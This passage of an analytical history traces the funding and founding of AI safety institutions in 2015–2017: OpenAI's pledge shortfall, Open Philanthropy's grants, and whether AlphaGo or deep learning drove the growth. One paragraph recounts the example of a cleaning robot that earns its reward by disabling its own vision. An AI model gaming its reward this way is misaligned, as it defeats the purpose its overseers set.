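Sutskever was calmer. In a reply published by OpenAI, he wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Programs were still doing "pretty badly" with language, for example. He also thought good ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers. He knew the research far better than Musk did, so the same news could alarm a donor without much changing an expert's estimate.

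Musk's alarm affected what OpenAI was willing to pay. When Brockman asked him how far to go in bidding for two researchers, one of whom earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, Musk told him to go higher and do whatever it took. OpenAI had already raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch to counter DeepMind's offers. Its new recruits were getting $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000.

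Much of the extra spending went to researchers whom Google, Facebook or DeepMind would otherwise have employed, so it raised pay more than it raised the number of AI researchers. Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per company researcher appears too low for OpenAI, where pay alone could reach that sum before the cost of offices and computers.

### From $1bn to $133m

OpenAI's donors gave much less than the announcement suggested. The backers named in December 2015 were Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon, the Indian company Infosys and Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, YC Research, which gave nothing. According to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*, tax filings show that the nonprofit had received $133.2m by the end of 2021, or about 13% of the pledge.

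OpenAI (2024) says Musk gave less than $45m and other donors gave more than $90m. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports $38m from Musk. The figures are roughly consistent, since $38m from Musk would leave about $95m from other donors. Some of that came from donors who had made no pledge in 2015, including Open Philanthropy, which promised $30m in 2017.

Broken promises do not fully explain the shortfall. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1bn in the next few years. Musk had proposed the figure partly to make OpenAI look like a serious rival to Google. The Tech Emails Files shows that three days after Musk's email about mental stress, Altman asked him for $20m a year for three years. Musk eventually gave about two thirds of that $60m.

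Musk also stopped donating before OpenAI had found another source of money. He withheld his donations in late 2017, during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company, and Hoffman covered salaries. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports Altman's testimony that OpenAI was running on "a shoestring" and raised just under $50m in 2018, half of its target. By then, OpenAI could no longer rely on Musk's promise to cover whatever others did not provide.

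Even $133m overstates OpenAI's contribution to the growth of AI safety, because safety was only a small part of its work. The $10m that Musk gave FLI therefore paid for far more safety research in these two years than the $1bn pledge did. The pledge did more for the field's prominence. It created a well-known company that declared a concern for safety and could later hire safety researchers.

### The lawsuit

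Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. Testifying on 28 April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026).

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

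The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. So the court never decided what the founders had promised one another in 2015, or whether they had kept those promises. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). In late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims, as Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*.

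The emails are the most valuable evidence about 2015 to come out of the case, because the senders wrote them before they had any reason to argue about OpenAI's purpose in court. But each side chose messages that helped it, and the emails leave out whatever the founders said in person.

### The donors' shares in DeepMind

Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all funded AI safety, and they had also invested in DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, before Google bought it. DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg met Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran.

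A few rich men who expected AI to be enormously important supported both DeepMind and AI safety, which makes it harder to test whether AlphaGo caused the growth of AI safety institutions. AlphaGo and the new institutions could have appeared at about the same time because they had some of the same backers, even if neither had much effect on the other. The test would be most reliable if AlphaGo had come from people with no connection to the field, so that its timing was unrelated to the field's funding.

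Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind when it was small, but they probably made only a modest difference to AlphaGo. Google owned DeepMind during most of the work on Go and supplied the computers, and Facebook was building a Go program too. Without the three investors, some company would probably still have produced a strong Go program, though perhaps a few years later and with less publicity.

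A second difficulty is that investors may learn of results before the public does. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. If something he saw at DeepMind in 2012 or 2013 frightened him, his gift to FLI was a response to new evidence about AI's abilities and therefore a demand-side cause, even though it came a year before the public heard of AlphaGo. Someone who compared the dates of gifts only with public events would wrongly count the money as supply.

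The problem is small for Thiel and Tallinn, because nothing they saw at DeepMind could have started their interest in AI. Thiel was supporting MIRI by 2006 and Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009, while DeepMind was founded in 2010. Their concern about AI, or at least their fascination with it, probably came first and helped make DeepMind an attractive investment.

Musk, who gave the most, is the difficult case. He invested in DeepMind before he made his large gifts, which is the expected order if something he learned privately as an investor prompted them. But Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 ended his shareholding before the company had a Go program that could beat professionals. Until then, he could have seen mainly a program that learned to play simple Atari games, which DeepMind had described publicly in December 2013. Any private warning he had as an investor was therefore about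 earlier, less striking results, and he may have been only slightly ahead of the public.

Musk could still have heard about AlphaGo from friends or recruits. OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for the same small group of researchers in late 2015, and Altman learned of DeepMind's planned counteroffers a day in advance. DeepMind's reports to its investors and Musk's letters from 2012 to 2014 would show more clearly what he knew and how he reacted. Without them, his gift to FLI is best treated as mainly supply-side, though there is a real possibility that private news about AI contributed.

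Unlike the technology donors, the Leverhulme Trust got its money from a soap manufacturer, William Lever, who died in 1925. In 2015 it awarded £10m to the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, in a competition that also funded new centres on forensic science, climate change and materials. The Trust had already decided to fund new research centres of some kind, so progress in AI can at most have helped the Cambridge proposal win.

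## Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's search for causes

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, decided to give away a fortune before they looked for causes, whereas Musk, Tallinn and Thiel were interested in AI before they funded work on its risks. If any donors would have funded AI safety regardless of what happened in AI research, Moskovitz and Tuna are the most likely to have done so.

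### A fortune without a cause

Tuna, a former journalist, and Moskovitz were still in their twenties when they joined the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity (Cha, 2014, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*). Forbes then estimated their fortune at $8.1bn. *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna Set to Ramp Up Giving in 2015* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015) reports that the couple had spent three years planning and would commit to their first causes that year. An earlier *Chronicle* article, published when Moskovitz was 29, gave Forbes's estimate as $5.2bn.

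The couple aimed to give away the vast majority of this money in their lifetimes and leave no endowment. If $8.1bn earned 5% a year above inflation, they would have to give about $470m every year to use it up in 40 years. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put their total giving at more than $4bn and their fortune at $20bn, so the fortune had grown faster than they could give it away.

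In 2015 their advisers weren't yet trying to spend at that rate. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), they set the year's budget at 5% of the available capital. That was the minimum American law requires private foundations to pay out and roughly the return the couple could expect, so the capital would hold steady while the advisers learned. On Forbes's estimate, the budget would have been about $405m.

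| Year | Recommended by Open Philanthropy | Given to charities GiveWell recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about $8m | about $14m |
| 2015 | under $20m | about $69m |
| 2016 | over $100m | $50m |
| 2017 | well over $100m | about $90m |

The first figure for 2014 is the sum of the grants listed by the GitHub user riceissa (2017). Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* gives the figures for 2015 and 2016, and his *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* gives those for 2017. The $69m for 2015 combines $25m for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, with $44.4m that GiveWell recommended in November 2015 and Good Ventures awarded in January 2016.

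Even in 2015, the couple gave less than $90m, about 1% of their fortune and less than a quarter of the budget. Farquhar estimated that all the AI safety work in the world that year cost $3.28m, which they could have paid without cutting any other grant.

### Too few people to spend it

Open Philanthropy lacked staff. At the start of 2015, only six people, including Tuna, spent more than half their time on it. A team that small couldn't investigate every promising cause, and GiveWell wrote that November that the project was short of time relative to funding.

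Its plan for fixing this predated all the AlphaGo results. The top goal for 2014 was to make "substantial commitments" to causes in two categories, American policy and global catastrophic risks. Each commitment would probably mean having at least one person work on the cause for several years and being ready to spend $5m to $30m a year. By March 2015, Open Philanthropy had revised the plan. It would keep a longer list of causes and wait for a "big bet", meaning either a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5m.

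Open Philanthropy spent most of 2015 hiring, and its team roughly doubled by the following spring. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky announced that the group would slow its hiring and focus on making grants, because its managers couldn't take on many more people. Its total grants then rose from under $20m to over $100m. Since Open Philanthropy was giving more in general, some growth in its AI grants would be expected even without any news about AI. But the general increase doesn't explain why AI was among the causes that benefited.

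AI could also be funded because GiveWell made exceptions to its usual standard. GiveWell normally recommended a grant only if it looked substantially better than giving the same sum directly to extremely poor people. Nobody could make that comparison for research on a hypothetical future technology. But GiveWell relaxed the standard for causes it was still exploring, and dropped the comparison altogether for the earliest grants, whose main purpose was to learn about a field.

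### The decisions about AI

The staff chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and AI moved up their list over more than two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Staff begin investigating AI risk |
| January 2015 | After a pause, two representatives attend the Puerto Rico conference |
| March 2015 | AI ranks below biosecurity |
| May 2015 | Staff tell FLI to expect at least $1m |
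| August 2015 | Grant of $1,186,000 to FLI |
| September 2015 | AI's priority rises and a contractor starts work |
| **27 January 2016** | **DeepMind announces AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui** |
| **9–15 March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| April 2016 | AI becomes a "major priority" for the year |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky publishes the case for it |
| August 2016 | Grant of $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
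| March 2017 | Grant of $30m to OpenAI |

GiveWell's staff had been in touch with MIRI and Tallinn since 2011, partly because many GiveWell readers were interested in MIRI. The 2014 inquiry was more systematic. GiveWell's write-up of the cause lists interviews with three senior computer scientists, beginning with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon on 19 February. The staff then waited for the Puerto Rico conference before going further.

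In March 2015, after the conference, Open Philanthropy called AI "highly important and worthy of investment" but ranked biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks) first. Its staff considered biological risks the most threatening on their list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". They put biosecurity ahead of AI because it was a large, complicated field with plenty for a full-time specialist to do, while few people worked on AI risk and Musk had just promised them $10m. AI shared the second tier with geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks.

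Six months later the staff had changed their minds about whether AI needed a specialist. Karnofsky (2015) reported in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* on 17 September that the field was changing rapidly, with growing interest and more projects, and might now justify a full-time post. Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, had begun to investigate it in more depth as a contractor, and later took the job permanently. So growth that other people had started, partly with Musk's money, gave Open Philanthropy a reason to add to it. Karnofsky also admitted that his staff had spent too long on the FLI grant, at the expense of their search for a biosecurity specialist.

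The largest commitment of staff came in April 2016, at least three weeks after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each give it significant time. Both men were generalists who also helped choose new causes, so they would have less time for that work. Karnofsky expected the group to do less of its other work, and cited the demands of AI as one reason for setting no spending target for scientific research that year. He set none for AI either, though he hoped for at least $10m in each of three other causes.

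Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell when Karnofsky published the full case in May. He wrote that few AI grants were ready to make, which would normally have counted against the cause. He wanted senior staff to spend a year finding or creating better ones. His team had asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations and had held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. However, several prominent researchers they suspected of scepticism had declined to talk, so the sample probably understated the field's scepticism.

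The evidence counts somewhat against AlphaGo as the cause of the decision. Karnofsky credited investigations "over the last few months", and Dewey had begun his before DeepMind announced anything about Go. Neither the April post nor the May post mentions AlphaGo in its main text, and Karnofsky's example of a program that learns from rewards was DeepMind's Atari player, which was more than two years old. But people don't always list everything that influenced them. Karnofsky's May argument for such a high priority also relied on an estimate that very powerful AI might arrive within 20 years, and recent progress could have affected that estimate.

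### When one donor displaces another

A donor who wants a project to happen but doesn't care who pays for it has a reason to hold back when someone else offers to pay. GiveWell called this the "giver's dilemma". If Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, each gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to give.

GiveWell faced this problem every year when it advised Good Ventures, and considered three rules for dealing with other donors. Suppose a charity can use $10m and the other donors raise their gifts from $4m to $5m.

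| Good Ventures' rule | Its gift when others give $4m | Its gift when others give $5m | Effect of the extra $1m on the charity's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $6m | $5m | None |
| Match other donors | $4m | $5m | +$2m |
| Give a fixed half of the gap | $5m | $5m | +$1m |

If a funder covers whatever other donors leave unfunded, its money completely displaces theirs, while matching their donations attracts more. For most of its charities' needs, GiveWell recommended in 2015 that Good Ventures pay a fixed share, because this would not change other donors' incentives to give. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for the most valuable needs in full.

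GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a case from 2014. GiveWell thought SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms, could use $6.3m. A donor who wanted SCI to have more told GiveWell about plans to give $1m. If GiveWell had subtracted that gift from its target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3m and the donor would have added nothing. If it had ignored the gift, SCI would have received $7.3m. They settled on $6.8m, so the $1m gift raised SCI's income by $0.5m.

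Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes from a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali cover research on "warm glow" giving, in which donors enjoy contributing personally, and on people who give to look generous. Such donors have less reason to withdraw when somebody else gives, so others' gifts should displace less of their giving. Open Philanthropy was closer to the calculating donor in the dilemma because it scored causes partly on neglectedness.

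### Musk's money and the FLI grant

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure what Musk's gift had left for them to fund, and they planned to follow FLI's competition closely to see where gaps remained. They were similarly unsure whether the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would bring much new money into biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy decided to fund AI safety research after seeing the applications to FLI's grant competition. Howie Lempel, who ran its work on catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Amodei. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals, because it had only $6m of Musk's money for this round. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1m more. After the review panel met in June, Open Philanthropy set its contribution at $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

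Open Philanthropy's staff had considered whether Musk might pay for the extra projects himself. But he had capped his contribution from the start and they thought he was unlikely to raise it, so they had little to gain by waiting. They were less sure about other funders. Some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, though the staff doubted that most would have.

Musk's gift made it easier for Open Philanthropy to give. FLI had already advertised for applicants and recruited expert reviewers, so Open Philanthropy's small staff did not have to organise its own competition. Open Philanthropy also worried that good academics would lose interest in the subject if FLI turned them down, and a modest sum could prevent some of those rejections.

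Open Philanthropy's money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend at a rate of $2m a year for three years. If FLI had awarded $300,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, the three-year projects could have used only $1.7m a year, leaving $300,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such restriction, so it could support short projects. Lempel also helped applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

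In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its grant, though FLI might have funded some of them by reducing other awards. FLI would have held the competition anyway, and Open Philanthropy judged the grant's extra effect on the wider field to be "probably relatively small". Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth his time.

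Other donors continued to affect Open Philanthropy's choices. By May 2016 Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale who was focused on AI risk. He counted this as evidence that the cause was still neglected. He also expected more philanthropists to adopt Open Philanthropy's approach in later years and fund some of the best projects themselves, which was a reason to give early.

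Support from other donors could also make Open Philanthropy willing to give more, because it disliked providing too large a share of any organisation's budget. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust helped fund Russell's centre in Berkeley, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported. Open Philanthropy had serious reservations about MIRI's research, and limited its 2016 grant to $500,000 partly because a larger one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. The next year it promised MIRI $3.75m over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

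### How much went to AI

The list by riceissa dates each grant to the month of its award. Karnofsky's annual review counts a grant once he and Tuna have approved it, which is closer to the decision date but can be months before the award.

| Year | AI grants by date of award | AI grants by date of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | none | none |
| 2015 | $1.19m | $1.19m |
| 2016 | $6.55m | about $11m |
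| 2017 | at least $39.7m | at least $35m |

Two grants account for the difference in 2016. Karnofsky and Tuna approved about $2m for FHI and $2.4m for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms that year, but the list dates the awards to March and July 2017. The 2017 totals are minimums because the list ends in August, although they also include the October grant to MIRI. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* confirms the two largest awards of 2016, to Russell's centre and MIRI. The totals exclude $100,000 that FLI received in March 2016 for its running costs, because Open Philanthropy classed FLI's work as covering catastrophic risks in general.

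Open Philanthropy awarded $6.55m in 2016, almost the same as the $6.56m that Farquhar estimated the entire field spent that year. The similarity is a coincidence and doesn't show that Open Philanthropy funded the whole field. Most of the $6.55m went to Russell's centre, which received it in August to spend over several years, whereas Farquhar's estimate covers work done during 2016.

A more realistic, though rough, estimate is that Open Philanthropy probably paid for $1m to $2m of the field's work in 2016, or 20% to 40% of the increase since 2014. If FLI's grantees spent 37% of their money that year, as Farquhar assumed, Open Philanthropy's share of that spending was about $440,000. MIRI could have spent its $500,000 by December, but the Berkeley centre had only a few months to spend its grant. The grants Open Philanthropy approved in 2016 did more to secure the field's income for later years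 than to pay for work in 2016.

The 2017 total depends heavily on one grant. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10m a year for three years, almost three times as much as all its AI approvals of 2016. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger partnership, in which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this influence. If powerful AI arrived sooner than people expected, a company that built advanced systems would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

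Little of OpenAI's work was on safety. Without the OpenAI grant, the known AI decisions of 2017 come to about $5m, less than half the 2016 total, though grants missing from the list would narrow the gap. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it harder to treat the grant as the result of an impartial search, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

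### Would the money have reached AI anyway?

The couple's promise to give away their fortune made large gifts almost certain, but gifts to AI were not, because Open Philanthropy investigated many causes that it then did not pursue. For example, it published a report on the dangers of atomically precise manufacturing and had no plans to follow it up. In March 2015 it ranked geomagnetic storms level with AI, yet the list of grants through August 2017 includes only one for them, of $493,425 for research in Cape Town.

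Open Philanthropy would probably have stopped at a report on AI too if computer scientists at the Puerto Rico conference had produced a convincing objection, or if Musk's money had covered all the good proposals. It also needed someone like Dewey, who already knew the field. FLI, Musk and the older institutes therefore did much to bring the fortune to AI, and the pressure to spend it doesn't fully explain why it went there.

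However, AI had passed these tests by September 2015, four months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win. Karnofsky also wrote in May 2016 that he would have kept AI as a focus area, though with a lower priority, even if he had seen a negligible chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, within 20 years. Open Philanthropy would therefore very likely have had an AI programme without AlphaGo, though earlier progress in AI may have helped persuade the experts it had consulted.

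The extra time from Karnofsky and Beckstead is the part of the 2016 decision that AlphaGo could most plausibly have caused. The money needs less explanation because in 2014, before choosing which catastrophic risks to work on, Open Philanthropy had already imagined spending $5m to $30m a year on a major cause. The $11m that Karnofsky and Tuna approved in 2016 was towards the lower end of that range.

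The OpenAI grant is much harder to describe as inevitable. It took the 2017 total above that range, and Open Philanthropy justified its size partly by the chance that powerful AI would come early. OpenAI also didn't exist when the search for causes began.

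## The evidence that advances in AI drove the growth

Open Philanthropy gave AI so much senior staff time in 2016 partly because Karnofsky thought very powerful AI might arrive within 20 years. If recent AI results led him to that view, they help explain why AI got so much of that time, which the size of Good Ventures' fortune can't explain. Several other people who started or redirected AI safety programmes in 2016 also commented on AI's progress, and their comments are the most direct evidence for a demand-side explanation.

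### How a result could lead to an institution

A surprising AI result may convince people that powerful AI will come sooner than they had thought. The danger then seems more urgent, and someone commits money or staff to reducing it. Suppose a donor believes that today's safety research will help only if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, because later systems will work too differently. If a result raises the donor's estimate of the chance of powerful AI arriving by then from 2% to 10%, the expected value of the research rises fivefold, and the donor might now rank it first, ahead of several causes that had ranked above it.

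AlphaGo surprised people. During the Seoul match, Le Roux reported for the news agency AFP in *Rise of the Machines* (2016) that until five months earlier, people had thought computers were at least a decade from mastering Go. One expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) considered AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

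Experts disagreed about what to conclude from the surprise. The computer scientist Michael Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, called the victory over Lee Sedol impressive but relatively narrow. Even readers of Less Wrong, who were more inclined than most to worry about AI, were divided in *[Link] AlphaGo*. One thought that programs, having surpassed people at vision and Go, would soon surpass them at everything else. Another thought AlphaGo was no more informative than neural networks' success at recognising images in 2012. A third objected that Go, unlike most problems people face, has fixed rules and no hidden information. A surprise at Go should lead someone to expect advanced AI sooner only if they think the same methods will work elsewhere.

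### Karnofsky's 20-year estimate

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. His concept of transformative AI was broader than Bostrom's superintelligence. AI would qualify if, for example, it could do most of the world's paid work at about the cost of employing people, even if it lacked many human abilities.

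The estimate raised the priority of AI, but Karnofsky wrote in a second post for Open Philanthropy that month that AI would have been a focus area without it. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist because new research fields grow slowly. The shorter timeline also weakened his earlier doubt that the work was tractable. He had thought that engineers would build transformative AI with methods so different from existing ones that research done at the time would be useless, and this was less likely if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. His doubts had also weakened because conversations about technical problems had persuaded him that some work was worth doing however long AI took.

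Karnofsky could have reached the 10% figure without hearing of any new AI result. In a survey published by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within 20 years of 2016. However, Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and he gave the survey little weight.

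He relied much more on long discussions with three researchers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had spent several months with three other people listing the "core open problems" in AI, or important kinds of reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. It was not clear that the list was long or that any problem on it required decades of trial and error, and many of the problems might have overlapping solutions. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

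Recent progress mattered because it suggested that a few general methods might solve many different problems. Dewey chose four examples based on how much they had impressed or surprised academic researchers.

| Area | Progress | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.6%, against 5.1% for a trained person | 2010–2015 |
| Speech recognition | Error rate on a standard test fell from about 24% to about 8% | 2011–2015 |
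| Go | AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol | October 2015 and March 2016 |
| Wider uses of deep learning | One system learned many Atari games, and others translated phrases and described images | Mostly 2014–2015 |

Karnofsky thought it was debatable whether AlphaGo's performance should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had used. Without Go, the list would still have supported most of his argument. In Open Philanthropy's retrospective, he recalled that he had significantly changed his mind about timelines during 2015, before DeepMind announced any AlphaGo result. AlphaGo therefore probably did not start the change, but it may have made him more confident, since the discussions of open problems continued into the spring of 2016.

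Some of his evidence about the pace of AI came from other donors' decisions. He thought researchers might underestimate future progress if they ignored the growth in money and staff, and he cited the $1bn that OpenAI's backers had pledged as one example. The backers gave only a small part of it, but the pledge may have helped convince another funder that AI was speeding up.

### Tools and agents

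Deep learning also weakened Karnofsky's 2012 objection that engineers might build AI as tools rather than agents. He had guessed that people could generally see how a program reached its answers, and that an effective tool would be no harder to build than an effective agent.

Deep learning counted against the first guess, since the reasoning of a large neural network is extremely hard to follow. Reinforcement learning counted against the second. A program that learns by acting and receiving rewards is already a simple agent, so engineers using this method may find an agent much quicker to build than a tool. Karnofsky had always accepted that he might be wrong on both points, and the excitement around the two methods persuaded him that he probably was.

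This is a demand-side cause, because evidence about AI made the danger seem more serious. But it doesn't fit the definition of a capability shock, since the evidence concerned the kind of AI that engineers would build, not how soon they would build it. AlphaGo can't have been responsible. Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger by early 2015, mainly because of the reception of Bostrom's book.

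### Russell and the Berkeley centre

Among the founders, Stuart Russell made the most direct statement about AlphaGo. During the match in Seoul, he told AFP that AI's unexpectedly fast progress "makes the question of the long-term outcome more urgent", as Le Roux reported. He added that keeping powerful AI under human control would require an entirely new research discipline. Five months later, he opened a centre for such research at Berkeley.

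Yet Russell had reacted in much the same way to an earlier result. DeepMind's Atari program had learned to beat people at video games within hours. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), a Quanta Magazine interview from a year before the Seoul match, Russell remarked that if a newborn baby did that, "you would think it was possessed". He was already working on how machines could learn human values by watching people. His concern dated back at least to the 1994 edition of his textbook, which had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he later traced the core of his approach, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, to an idea he had in Paris. AlphaGo was one of several results that reinforced a view he had long held.

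Russell mainly lacked money. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains that he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He estimated the centre could spend $1.5m to $2m in its first year. His existing grants from FLI and DARPA, the American military's research agency, came to about $620,000, and the Leverhulme Trust had promised him $1.5m over ten years. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting his work several times before, but the talks about a centre became concrete only after Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority for 2016.

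AlphaGo could therefore have led to the centre opening sooner mainly by changing Open Philanthropy's priorities, not Russell's. Open Philanthropy explained the grant by citing the value of academic centres in building a new field and Russell's unusual combination of seniority and concern about AI. It didn't mention AlphaGo or any other recent result. Neither did Russell in his statement at the launch, where he said he was thrilled to work on what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age" (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). These omissions are only modest evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because a grant announcement usually explains why the recipient deserves the money without explaining the timing.

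### Why machine learning researchers took up safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five problems for machine learning researchers to work on. Its introduction names Go as one of four areas of rapid progress, along with computer vision, video games and self-driving vehicles. But it attributes the growing need for safety research to broad trends: reinforcement learning was showing more promise, programs were operating in more complex settings, and people were letting AI systems control more things directly.

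One example from Amodei and colleagues is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess. It could earn the reward by disabling its own vision. A very simple robot would never discover this trick, and they suggest that this may be why researchers had paid so little attention to such problems. By 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought the problems were ready for experiments.

Progress in AI can therefore lead to more safety research even when it doesn't surprise researchers or shorten their timelines. A researcher who expects human-level AI to take a century may still study why a program cheats, once programs capable of cheating exist. This may help explain why people trained in machine learning became interested in the 2010s, when MIRI had already been making its case for more than a decade. It also makes the number of safety researchers a less reliable measure of how alarmed people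 are.

AlphaGo can't have introduced Steinhardt, Amodei or Paul Christiano to the subject, since all three had taken part in FLI's conference or grant competition in 2015. The paper also doesn't independently support Karnofsky's view of AI's progress, because three of its authors were the advisers he relied on most.

### MIRI, FHI and DeepMind after the Seoul match

Seven weeks after the match, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would spend most of at least the next year on machine learning systems. Its older agenda was agnostic about timing. The change seems to have begun earlier, so it may not have been a response to AlphaGo. MIRI had mostly studied AI that improves itself, but in mid-March Yudkowsky (2016) mentioned in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that it was just starting to consider AI with little or no self-improvement.

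Yudkowsky mainly used AlphaGo to illustrate arguments he had made for years. For example, he had long held that AI might improve in sudden jumps, and DeepMind went from beating Fan Hui to overwhelming Lee Sedol in only five months. The result impressed him, but he didn't announce a new programme in response.

A year later, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) did report that its research staff considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. One of the four reasons was AlphaGo, which had shown that existing methods met surprisingly few obstacles when a company applied enough computing power to a hard game. The other three were growing excitement and funding in AI, researchers' greater openness to general intelligence as a goal, and signs that AI groups could make money.

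The new estimate led MIRI to put more effort into its relationships with OpenAI and DeepMind and into problems that the methods of the time might raise, though MIRI said it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons. FHI reported in 2017 that Bostrom had begun a project on what the AI safety community could do if AGI came soon. In both cases, expectations of faster progress influenced what an existing institute worked on.

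MIRI's finances show little sign that AlphaGo alarmed its ordinary donors. Its budget rose by only 6% in 2016, and its single fundraiser that year missed its initial target. Strong support at the end of the year still brought its income to $2.29m, up from $1.58m. If that total includes the $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, it accounted for about 70% of the increase.

It is harder to judge whether advances in AI led DeepMind to form its safety group. Business Insider reported that the company had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for the group, but could not establish when it had formed. Krakovna had helped found FLI in 2014, so her interest in safety predated AlphaGo. DeepMind's founders had also shown an interest in safety by attending the Puerto Rico conference. They may still have decided to fund the group because their own systems were improving so quickly.

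### AlphaGo, deep learning or private knowledge

People who attribute the growth to progress in AI may mean any of three causes. The narrowest is AlphaGo. A broader one is the series of deep-learning results that began with image recognition in 2012. The third is private knowledge of advances, which could have led people in or near the laboratories to act before the public knew about them.

| Institution or decision | AlphaGo alone | Deep learning since 2012 | Private knowledge |
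|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's grants, 2015 | Too early | Plausible | Possible, through Musk |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Too early for the plan | Plausible | Possible |
| Leverhulme Centre, 2015 | Too early | Plausible | No known link |
| Open Philanthropy's priority for AI, 2016 | A small part at most | Likely in part | Possible, through its advisers |
| Berkeley centre, 2016 | Mainly through its funder | Likely in part | Mainly through its funder |
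| DeepMind's safety group, 2016 | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

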